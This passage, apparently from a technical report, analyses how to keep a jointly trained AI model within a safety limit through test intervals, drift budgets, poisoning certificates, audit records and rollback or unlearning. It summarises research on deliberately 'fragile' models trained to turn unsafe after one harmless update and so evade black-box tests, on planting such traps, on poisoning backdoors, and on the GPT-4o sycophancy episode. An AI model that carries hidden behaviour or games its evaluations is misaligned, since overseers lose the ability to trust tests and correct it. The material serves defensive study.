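Suppose a test shows that C(θ) ≤ −m, so the model has a margin of at least m, and suppose one merged update can raise C by at most ε. After k more updates, C is at most −m + kε. This stays at or below zero as long as

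k ≤ m/ε

so the server has to test again within m/ε updates.

In the running example, the assistant's measured rate is 2% and the limit is 5%, a gap of 3 points. Subtracting two standard errors, or 0.9 points, leaves a margin of 2.1 points. If no merged update can add more than 0.1 points, the server can safely merge 21 updates before the next test.

The interval shrinks as the model approaches the limit. This table gives the number of updates allowed before the next test, with the same cap of 0.1 points:

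| Prompts in the test | Measured rate 2% | Measured rate 3% | Measured rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 9 | Hold |
| 10,000 | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 18 | 8 |

A bigger test adds little when the model is far from the limit, because even a perfect measurement would allow only 30 updates at 2%. It helps more at 4%, where the smallest test can't show that the model is still within the limit.

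A run of 3,600 rounds with a test every 21 updates has about 170 tests. To keep the total chance of a misleading result near 5%, the server would have to subtract about 3.6 standard errors each time instead of two, which would shorten the first interval to 14 updates. If training continues during a test, any updates the server merges before the result arrives also count towards the interval.

The rule matters most when people use untested models, as in an open run where contributors may download a new model every round. If the server releases only models that have passed the gate, the interval between tests affects how much training the server may have to discard when a candidate fails, but not what users receive.

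### Anthropic's trigger for accumulated fine-tuning

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, used to tie some of its testing to accumulated change. The tests concerned dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons, in models that one company trained by itself. But the timing problem was much the same. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment once it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

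- a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities.

The choice of baseline determined whether a series of small increases would trigger an assessment. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, comparing it with its predecessor would never show the fourfold increase needed to trigger one. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the third new model has 3.4 times the effective compute and the fourth has 5.1 times, so the fourth triggers an assessment. This baseline moves only after a full assessment, and the assessment itself used capability thresholds set in advance.

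The policy also let Anthropic shorten the interval when a model was just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. But the company measured accumulated fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no better metric, so a month of heavy fine-tuning counted the same as a month with almost none.

The interval between evaluations had originally been three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Developers training a model collaboratively face the same choice between frequent and thorough tests.

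The fine-tuning trigger no longer appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic now commits to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, or when it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These comparisons still cover accumulated change, but the policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic can also release models between the regular reports, so those reports do not serve as checkpoint gates.

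### Where could a cap on each update come from?

The 21-update interval depends on the 0.1-point cap, which is hard to justify. The server could measure each update's effect, but that would take hundreds of thousands of prompts, as with the smaller effects discussed earlier. Testing every merged model on 1,000 prompts would take far less computation and make the interval rule unnecessary.

A mathematical cap would be more trustworthy. If C can change by at most L per unit of distance the parameters move, and the server shortens any merged update longer than s to length s, then ε = Ls. The server controls s, but finding L requires the same kind of worst-case analysis as the boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, and has the same drawback for deep networks.

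The server could also use the largest increase it has seen so far. That may be reasonable when the contributors are honest and their data stay similar, but it gives no protection against a contributor that behaves well at first and then changes. Even ordinary training can produce large jumps. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single training step on maths problems cut an ordinary model's share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests from 85.2% to 78.6%. The model was Mistral-7B, and the drop of 6.6 points is 66 times the cap in the example.

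### Models that fail after one harmless update

The main subject of *Hair-Trigger Alignment* is a much larger jump. Bakman and colleagues start from a set O of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with an answer that provides them. They define two kinds of alignment:

- A model is statically O-aligned if it never produces a forbidden output for the corresponding input.
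- A model is V-robust O-aligned if it also stays O-aligned after one gradient step on a dataset V, whatever the size of the step.

Their first theorem concerns black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's outputs. Under mild conditions, for any non-empty O and V, static alignment does not imply V-robustness, and no black-box test can certify V-robustness, even with unlimited queries. This holds even if V is harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

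Different weights can produce the same behaviour but respond differently to training. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x. Model A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, while model B has w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01. Both return every input unchanged, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. If we then train each for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 0.9, using the loss ½(f(x) − 0.9)² and a learning rate of 0.01, they diverge. In model A, both weights fall by 0.001, and the model becomes 0.998x. In model B, the large w₁ makes the gradient for w₂ 100 times as big as in model A, so w₂ drops from 0.01 to −0.09 and the model becomes −9x.

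Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They take two linear layers, W₂W₁, and insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them. The new layers, W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁, still multiply to W₂W₁, so the outputs stay the same while the gradients change. They choose A so that one step on V makes the model give one particular forbidden output. The full proof uses squared loss and updates only the last two layers, though they say it extends to other losses.

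The second theorem is about how much misbehaviour a model can hide, measured as the number of forbidden pairs it produces after the step. Static alignment puts no upper limit on this number, which can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. A wider layer leaves more freedom in the choice of A, so one matrix can satisfy more conditions at once.

Shortening updates doesn't fully solve the problem. If the server limited model B's step to the same length as model A's, B would become about 0.86x, which is still a change about 70 times as large as A's. The constant L in the cap therefore depends on the model's weights, and testing its behaviour cannot reveal L.

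### The experiments on language models

To test whether this can happen in real language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to be fragile. One part of the training loss rewarded good answers from the current model. The other part simulated one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and rewarded bad answers from the updated model.

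They built separate fragile models for three kinds of failure. For jailbreak safety, another model judged the answers to harmful requests in a test set called AdvBench. For honesty, they measured how often the model answered trivia questions correctly. For privacy, they used facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows each fragile model before any update and after a single step on one of four datasets:

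| Fragile model and measure | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safe answers | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, safe answers | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama, correct trivia answers | 54.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 54.9% |
| Mistral, correct trivia answers | 61.4% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 52.8% |
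| Llama, private facts revealed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral, private facts revealed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% |

The ordinary versions of both models changed far less. Before the update, the ordinary Mistral gave safe answers to 85.2% of AdvBench prompts, so a gate that used this test would have ranked the fragile version higher.

A step on maths problems set off much less misbehaviour than a step on general instructions. The method also failed when Bakman and colleagues trained the models for a step ten times smaller. The resulting models either did badly before the update or didn't get worse after it.

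A further experiment tested the prediction about size by training Llama to reveal random sequences only after an update, using add-on weights of four sizes. The number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the number of trainable weights.

All of these models were deliberately made fragile, so the results prove that such models can exist but don't show how often ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues leave that question open, although they think milder forms, such as failure after several harmless updates, may occur naturally. The rewritten networks in the proof give the same outputs as the originals on every input, but a broad enough test might distinguish a fragile language model from a normal one. However, an attacker who knew the test could add its prompts to the first part of the training loss.

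### What this means for a shared run

None of this undermines a gate that tests every merged model before release. If a harmless update sets off the hidden behaviour, the next test measures the result and the server withholds the model. The theorem is a problem when the server's operator skips tests because they expect each update to have a small effect. In a fragile model, a single update could have an effect many times larger than the margin.

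It is also unclear whether a contributor could plant such a trap in a shared model. Bakman and colleagues controlled all the training, but a contributor would have to supply the starting model or steer the merged model into a fragile state. Other contributors' harmless updates might then set off the trap in the next round. The server's tests would show a sudden failure that seemed to come from an honest contributor's update.

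The danger is greatest at the end of the run, because the final model can pass its last test and then fail when someone fine-tunes it for their own purposes, after the server has stopped testing it.

### Trial updates and inspecting internals

One response is to test how the model behaves after further training. Before the final release, the server makes several copies of the model, briefly trains each on different harmless data, and tests them all. With ten copies and 1,000 prompts each, this takes 10,000 answers, compared with 3.6 million for testing the model on 1,000 prompts after each of 3,600 rounds. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because it requires access to the weights.

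The result of a trial depends heavily on its data. A trial step on general instructions would have exposed the fragile Llama's jailbreak problem at once, but after a step on maths problems, 92.3% of the model's answers were still safe. The trials should include the kinds of data people are likely to use for fine-tuning. They should also cover several step sizes and more than one step, since a model that stays safe after one update may fail after ten. Even then, passing shows only that the model stayed safe after those particular updates. An attacker who knew the trial data could probably train the model to behave well after those updates and badly after others, so the server should keep the data secret.

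The server can also inspect the weights directly. In the small example, it would see that one of model B's weights is 10,000 times the other. It could rescale both to 1, which would remove the trap without changing the model's outputs. Rescaling should also work for LoRA add-ons, which are products of two matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It may not work on the fragile language models, because their fragility came from training and not from a simple rescaling.

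A more general check would use gradients. The server could compute the direction in which harmless training would move the model and calculate how quickly harmful answers become more likely as the model moves that way. This is a linear approximation, so it could miss a trap that depends on curvature. Bakman and colleagues call for tests that use a model's internals but don't provide one.

Contributors who download the whole model can run both of these checks themselves, but outside evaluators often can't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators from outside AI companies often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers is limited to the kind of test the first theorem covers.

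## Can a whole training run be held to a limit on total change?

A server can limit how far a model moves from a fixed reference model over a whole run, which catches slow drift that tests of individual updates miss. But if the limit is tight enough to guarantee that a value constraint holds, the model can learn little. Researchers can also compute bounds that contain every model corrupted data could produce, though so far only for small models or the last layer of large ones. A stored record of the run lets an auditor check that training happened as declared, but not that the resulting model is acceptable.

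### A budget for distance

In the simplest version, the server keeps a copy of the reference model, θ⁰, and accepts a merged update only if the new model θ satisfies ‖θ − θ⁰‖ ≤ B. Suppose the assistant's failure rate starts at 2% and can rise by at most four percentage points per unit of distance from θ⁰. A limit of B = 0.75 then keeps the rate at or below 5% for any number of updates.

The server should measure the distance from the reference, not the total length of the steps, because steps that cancel out don't move the model closer to the limit. A hundred steps of 0.01 in random directions add up to a length of 1 but typically move the model by only 0.1.

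The server can also divide the budget among contributors, giving each of 25 contributors an allowance of 0.03. It keeps a running total of how far each contributor's updates have moved the model, and refuses any update that would take that total past 0.03. Even if all 25 push in the same direction, they move the model by 0.75 at most. Five colluding contributors can move it by only 0.15, which raises the failure rate to 2.6%. With only a shared budget, the same five could use up the whole budget and raise the rate to 5%.

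But honest contributors also use up their allowances. In the earlier one-parameter example, each biased contributor moves the model by 0.002 per round and uses up its allowance after about 15 rounds. Noise in an honest contributor's updates moves the model by about 0.004 per round in a random direction, so its total change reaches 0.03 after about 56 rounds on average. In a model with a million such parameters, the noise in one honest update would move the model by about 4, far more than the whole budget.

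### A budget for behaviour

The server can instead measure how much the model's answers have changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(z) and π(z) are the probabilities that the reference and the current model give to an answer z, then

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(z) ln(π(z)/π₀(z))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically.

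*TMS* (2026) proves that this divergence limits how much any score between 0 and 1 can change on average, and the assistant's failure rate is such a score. For a yes-or-no outcome, an exact calculation allows a larger budget than the general theorem. To raise the failure rate from 2% to 5%, the average divergence on harmful prompts has to be at least

0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.016

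so a server that keeps it below 0.016 keeps the rate below 5%, however the parameters have moved. The limit also covers behaviour on those prompts that nobody has written a test for. But 0.016 is very small. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so a 200-token answer leaves 0.00008 per token.

The order of the two models matters. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses D(π₀‖π), which is sensitive to the loss of things the reference could do, whereas D(π‖π₀) is more sensitive to new behaviour. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.01% to 5%, D(π‖π₀) is 0.26 and D(π₀‖π) is only 0.05.

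The server also can't get the total by adding up the divergence between each model and the next. For a small change Δθ, the divergence is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, as in the overlap score described earlier. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) sets a fixed budget for this quantity. It grows with the square of the distance, so after 60 identical steps with a divergence of k each, the model's divergence from the reference is about 3,600k, although the step divergences add up to only 60k.

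A softer option is to add a multiple of the divergence to the training loss, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes for fine-tuning. This penalty pulls the model back even where the original loss is flat. Suppose five biased contributors shift the average gradient by 0.1 in a flat direction x, and the penalty pulls back with a strength of 0.2x. The model then stops at x = 0.5, with a failure rate of 4%. If the five double their bias, it stops at x = 1, with a failure rate of 6%, so a penalty alone doesn't enforce a limit.

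### The comparison with privacy budgets

Differential privacy has used cumulative budgets for years. A training method is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The ε values of separate rounds add up, so 3,600 rounds with ε = 0.001 each have a total ε of at most 3.6. If the operator accepts a one-in-100,000 chance that the guarantee fails, a standard theorem lowers the total to about 0.29, because random variations in privacy loss partly cancel between rounds.

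*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for runs in which the operator decides along the way how much privacy loss to allow. A filter stops the run before it exceeds a set budget, and an odometer keeps a running total. *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that, under one way of measuring privacy loss, a filter needs no larger budget than a schedule fixed in advance. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) gives each person a separate budget, much like the allowance for each contributor described above.

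In private training, the server limits each person's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds noise of a known size, so it can calculate the worst-case privacy loss without looking at the data. The analogy with values fails because no comparable operation puts a known limit on how much an update changes an assistant's refusals. There is also no general rule for adding such changes up. In the earlier example with x and y, two updates that each left the failure rate at 2% raised it to 6% together. Further training can also reverse value drift, whereas a privacy loss is permanent, so a budget that only shrinks is needlessly strict for values.

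Differential privacy can still limit drift directly. If the whole run is ε-private for each contributor, the final model is at most e^(kε) times as likely to break the constraint with k corrupted contributors as it would be if everyone were honest. With ε = 0.1 and five corrupted contributors, a 1% chance becomes at most 1.65%, however long the run. With ε = 1, the factor is 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee also doesn't limit drift that honest contributors cause. And with only 25 contributors, hiding each one's influence well enough for a useful bound would probably take so much noise that the model learned little. Rose and Oprea (2026) review several certificates that start from differential privacy in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*.

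### Bounding every model an attacker could reach

A certificate can avoid pricing each update by bounding the whole training process. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute a box in parameter space that contains every model training could produce if up to n examples in each batch were corrupted. The box starts as a single point, the initial model. For each batch, the method does the following:

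1. It bounds the gradient that each example could have, for any model in the current box and any allowed corruption.
2. For each parameter separately, it assumes that the n most damaging examples are the corrupted ones, and works out the lowest and highest average gradient.
3. It moves the lower end of the parameter's range using the highest gradient, and the upper end using the lowest.

When training ends, the worst behaviour of any model in the box is the limit on what the attacker can achieve. If the attacker can substitute arbitrary data, training also has to limit the size of each example's gradient. Training with this calculation typically takes less than twice as long. The same approach could cover corrupted updates if the server limited their length.

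The box gets looser as training goes on. In the 25-contributor example, leave out the noise and suppose that five contributors can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1 in either direction. The honest data pull the model back, so it can never get further than x = 1 from the start. But the third step pairs the upper end of the range with the gradient at the lower end, where the honest data push x upwards. The pull that should hold the range together therefore widens it:

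| Rounds | Furthest x the attackers can reach | Furthest x in the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | about 21,000 |

After 100 rounds, the true worst-case failure rate is 4.5%, but the certificate guarantees only that the rate is no higher than 8.8%, and by 500 rounds it guarantees no limit at all.

In real networks, the bounds are also loose because the method assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, and they get looser with depth. The 2024 experiments used small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons for predicting electricity use. In the experiments on retinal scans and steering angles, training changed only the final dense layers. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

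Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured how loose the fast method's parameter ranges were on a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps with one possibly wrong label. The ranges had a total width of 339.7 under the fast method and 15.3 under an exact method. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and the exact one 54 minutes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) treats the entire training run and final test as one optimisation problem. Its experiments used single-layer linear models with at most 320 training examples. On one dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only for five or fewer wrong labels. Earlier methods certified an accuracy of 0% in the same classification settings. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*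 (2026) applies the fast method to language models with one to two billion parameters, but trains only a classifier on top of each. Its bounds, too, can become meaningless with greater depth or longer training.

### Certificates that don't loosen with every round

The box that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify avoids this growth because it describes which models are acceptable, not which ones training can reach. The guarantee is therefore as strong after 3,600 rounds as after one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the same idea for agents trained by reinforcement learning. A large box isn't necessarily useful, because the search for the largest one tends to let parameters that hardly matter change and freeze those the next task needs. On a digit-recognition task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised accuracy on the new digits from 20% to 73% by using some data from that task to choose the box.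 Their language-model experiments changed only a final linear layer.

Another approach is to train separate models and let them vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. They assume that one corrupted example gives an attacker full control of the vote of the copy trained on it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. On one graphics card, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

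The guarantees were weaker for safety training, which used only 20 copies. With one corrupted example, they covered every test prompt, ruling out a switch to the harmful answer's first token. With nine, they covered only 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model, unless prompts were certified together in a batch. If each organisation in a shared run trained its own copy, voting would also give up most of the benefit of training together, because no copy would learn from anyone else's data.

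All these certificates need a limit on how much data or how many updates an attacker controls, and a limit set at a small percentage may still be too high. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) computes bounds for attackers who, like Byzantine contributors, can react to training as it happens.

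### A record that an auditor can replay

Budgets and certificates are useful only if the server merged the updates it claims to have merged. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to check this, building on an earlier idea called proof of learning. The trainer divides the run into segments and, for each one, records the model at the start and end, the state of the training algorithm, and the data batches used. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of these checkpoints, so it can't alter them later without detection. After the fingerprint is published, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will rerun.

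Suppose a run of 3,600 rounds has 120 segments and the server has tampered with 12 of them. Rerunning 20 random segments would catch the tampering about 90% of the time. If the server has tampered with only one segment, the chance is one in six.

A shared run needs a few more checks. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that lets auditors detect when a server departs from its declared aggregation rule. The verification procedure in *Training Witnesses* (2026) tests whether the final model belongs to the recorded run, which would stop a server from releasing a different one. With a complete record, an auditor could also recalculate the model's distance from the reference and each contributor's share of that distance.

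Replaying the merge shows that the recorded inputs and rules produced the recorded model, but not that the inputs were acceptable or that the model meets its value constraint. If five contributors sent biased updates, the replay would reproduce the drift exactly and report no error.

Rounding differences between machines leave another gap. Even an honest segment doesn't reproduce exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate a small mismatch. A dishonest server could use that tolerance to push the model in the same direction every time. In the one-parameter example, a shift of 0.001 in each of 120 segments adds up to 0.12, which changes the failure rate by about half a percentage point. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare the direction of the mismatches across many segments.

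Storing the updates is also a problem. One vector per machine in a run like Agora's takes 5.7 terabytes, as calculated earlier, so 3,600 rounds of uncompressed updates would take about 20 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by deleting the segments that the draw did not select, but then no one can replay those segments if someone discovers a value problem months later.

### Distance is a poor measure of values

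A budget counts improvements as well as damage. If the assistant's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the divergence on harmful prompts is at least 0.008, half the allowance calculated above. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, up to a point, models moved further from their reference by safety training were safer after later fine-tuning, so a tighter budget would have excluded the safer models. A budget can also miss dangerous changes to the weights, because the answers to test prompts may stay almost the same, as they did in the fragile models described earlier.

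A budget also limits useful learning. *SAFE-DRIFT* treats this as a trade-off and looks for the small update that helps the target task most within the budget. In its approximation, if the drift budget is the only binding constraint, the gain grows with the square root of the budget, so halving the budget reduces the gain by about 29%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) makes the trade-off less severe by setting a tighter budget for high-risk examples than for low-risk ones. The shared assistant could have a tight budget on requests for weapons instructions and a loose one on ordinary chemistry questions, but the parties would have to know in advance which prompts matter for their values.

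### Resetting the reference

A model that keeps learning will eventually use up its budget, and the contributors will want to make the current model the new reference. If each new reference restores the full budget, total change is no longer limited. Suppose the failure rate has reached 5% and the server grants another 0.016 of divergence. The rate could then rise to about 9.4% before the budget runs out again.

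The parties can avoid this by moving the reference while keeping the 5% limit fixed. At each reset, the server tests the model on fresh prompts and sets a new divergence budget based on the headroom, which is the gap between the failure rate and the 5% limit. The budget is about 0.006 if the true failure rate is 3%, 0.001 if it is 4%, and zero if it is 5%. Because the test only estimates the failure rate, the server should use the upper end of the margin of error. Further training on good refusals before a reset can restore some of the headroom.

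Before training starts, the parties should agree on these rules, including who may approve a reset. A majority vote could let the contributors who caused the drift approve the drifted model as the new baseline. Stakeholders who can't accept a veto over every update could still accept one over resets, which are much rarer.

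## What can be undone once drift is found, and who is responsible?

Once a test shows that the shared assistant has passed its 5% limit, the parties can return to an earlier version, remove some contributors' influence, or train the model back towards the limit. For language models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, retraining needs far fewer resources than any other repair that researchers have tested. Removing contributors' influence helps only if a few of them caused most of the drift. If many small updates caused it, there may be no single contributor to blame.

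### Returning to a checkpoint

A rollback needs only a stored checkpoint of an earlier model. For an 8.6-billion-parameter model like the one in *Agora*, each checkpoint takes about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 170 of them would take about 3 terabytes. The main drawback is losing all the training since the checkpoint.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Tests of the combined model generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, began the rollback the following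 Monday, and completed it about 24 hours later.

Slow drift makes it harder to choose a checkpoint to roll back to, because a model that passed its test may already have drifted. Suppose the limit on the assistant's failure rate is 5%, each update adds 0.05 percentage points, and the last model to pass was at 4%. After a rollback to that model, 20 more updates of the same kind would bring the failure rate back to the limit.

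*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that chooses which checkpoint to restore after the server has identified the malicious contributors. Crab estimates how strongly those contributors affected each stored model, returns to the latest model whose estimate is below a threshold, and repeats the later training with the help of stored updates from the other contributors. In runs of 40 rounds, it went back to rounds 5 to 7 when few contributors were malicious and to round 2 or 3 when half were, so it kept little of the original training. On handwritten digits, with half the contributors malicious, Crab raised accuracy from 46.7% to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining from scratch.

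### Retraining without some contributors

Retraining from scratch without a contributor removes that contributor's influence, and researchers usually judge other removal methods by how closely they match the result. Retraining needs no stored updates, but the remaining contributors must still have their data and be willing to repeat the run. For a run like Agora's, retraining could take another 40 days on hundreds of machines.

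Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce the contributors' work by having the server estimate most of their new updates. During the original run, the server stores every model and every update. Recovery starts again from the initial model, and in each round the server estimates a remaining contributor's gradient as

ĝ = ḡ + H(θ̂ − θ̄)

Here ḡ is the gradient that the contributor sent in the same round of the original run, θ̄ is the original model in that round, θ̂ is the recovered model, and H describes how the gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose a contributor's gradient is 0.1x. If the original model was at x = 0.8, the contributor sent 0.08. If the recovered model is at x = 0.1 in the same round, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.8) = 0.01, which equals the contributor's actual gradient at x = 0.1.

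In a neural network, H changes with the model's parameters, so the server approximates it from past updates. The server also asks contributors for real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. In a test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 contributors had planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and matched the 7% error rate of full retraining, with 88% less work for the contributors. When the server only replayed the stored updates, the model did little better than guessing.

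Errors in the estimates can accumulate, just as small biases do in the original run. Cao and colleagues prove a bound only for strongly convex losses. If every estimate is within M of the true gradient and the learning rate is small, the recovered model is within about 2M/μ of the retrained one. In the earlier one-parameter example, M = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 give a bound of 0.2, or 0.8 points of failure rate. Lowering μ to 0.01 raises the bound to 2, or 8 points. The bound is therefore loosest in the nearly flat directions where drift can go furthest.

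FedRecover also needs a lot of storage. Its experiments used at most 200 gigabytes, but storing 3,600 rounds of updates from a run like Agora's would take about 20 petabytes, as calculated earlier.

### Newer methods that store less

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from the damaged model instead of the initial one. Their method, FAUN, averages each removed contributor's last ten updates, adjusts the average to be as harmful as possible on a small set of clean data, and subtracts the result from the model. It does this for ten rounds while the remaining contributors continue training. Those contributors then train normally for another 40 rounds.

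They compared FAUN with older methods on handwritten digits, with six of 20 contributors malicious. One attack had lowered accuracy to 70.4%, and a separate backdoor attack had worked 99.8% of the time. The times are for recovery from the first attack:

| Method | Updates the server stores | Accuracy after recovery | Backdoor success after recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
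| FedRecover | All | 92.7% | 0.5% | 790 s |
| FedEraser | Those from rounds at regular intervals | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | A selection of rounds and contributors | 93.6% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| FAUN | The most recent | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |

FedRecover took longer than retraining because it saves work for contributors but adds work for the server. FAUN was fastest, partly because it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. FAUN may do less well against slow drift, because if a contributor shifts its updates by 0.05 standard deviations, the noise in an average of ten updates is still about six times as large as the shift. The clean data would also have to show the behaviour that the constraint covers.

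*FedTrident* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which the server keeps a running sum of each contributor's updates and subtracts it from the model if it removes the contributor. This is an approximation, because the other contributors' later updates depended on the ones being removed. In the earlier example, five biased contributors moved the model to x = 1 while the honest data pulled it back toward 0. After 500 rounds, the five contributors' updates add up to about 4.2, so subtracting them would put the model at −3.2, whereas retraining would leave it near 0. If the loss were flat along x, there would have been no pull toward 0 and the subtraction would be exact.

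Undetected attackers can also interfere with a recovery. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack in which attackers send updates that keep the recovered model close to the damaged one. The paper's defence, UnlearnGuard, estimates contributors' updates as FedRecover does, but checks each estimate against the same contributor's stored updates and asks for a real update if the estimate is too far off. The defence worked in tests on handwritten digits, but its proof assumes that the server has already detected every malicious contributor.

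*FedCARE* (2026) warns that ordinary training can bring back part of what the server removed, even after a successful removal. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when a method uses only gradients from the data to be forgotten, its result depends on the order of earlier training stages, so a method that ignores this order can't always match retraining.

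The server may also remove an honest contributor by mistake. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a system that lets contributors restore their contributions without retraining the model from scratch.

### Training back towards the constraint

Extra training on good refusals doesn't require the server to keep a record of past updates or know who caused the drift. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In the Llama models, scores on general tests mostly stayed about the same or rose, but one model's reading-comprehension score fell by 10.6 points.

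Recovery may be this easy because fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact. Making one damaged model begin its answers with an apology cut its compliance with such requests from 59.6% to 2.1%, without any training. In another model, the same method only cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9%.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, used a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, which an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates. They trained on it for ten passes, which took one or two minutes of GPU time on a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the compliance rates for three models that had first been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples:

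| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended below their original rates, but Mistral and Qwen would still exceed a 5% limit. When the fine-tuning data were maths problems instead, the repair lowered maths accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

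These results concern refusals. Other values, such as fairness between groups, may be harder to restore. The parties should also test harmless requests after a repair, because the safety training that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied made one model refuse many more of them. If the same contributors keep sending the same kinds of updates, the drift will start again.

### Twelve contributors, one breach

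Suppose 12 contributors each send one update that adds 0.5 percentage points to the assistant's failure rate. The rate rises from 2% to 8%, past the 5% limit, and the parties want to know who caused the breach.

A leave-one-out test removes one contributor at a time and checks whether the failure rate falls back within the limit. Removing any single contributor lowers the rate from 8% to 7.5%, which is still over the limit, so the test identifies no one as responsible. The test works better if it measures the change in the failure rate, because it then detects the 0.5-point drop from each removal. This shows that each contributor added to the rate, but not how to divide responsibility for exceeding the limit.

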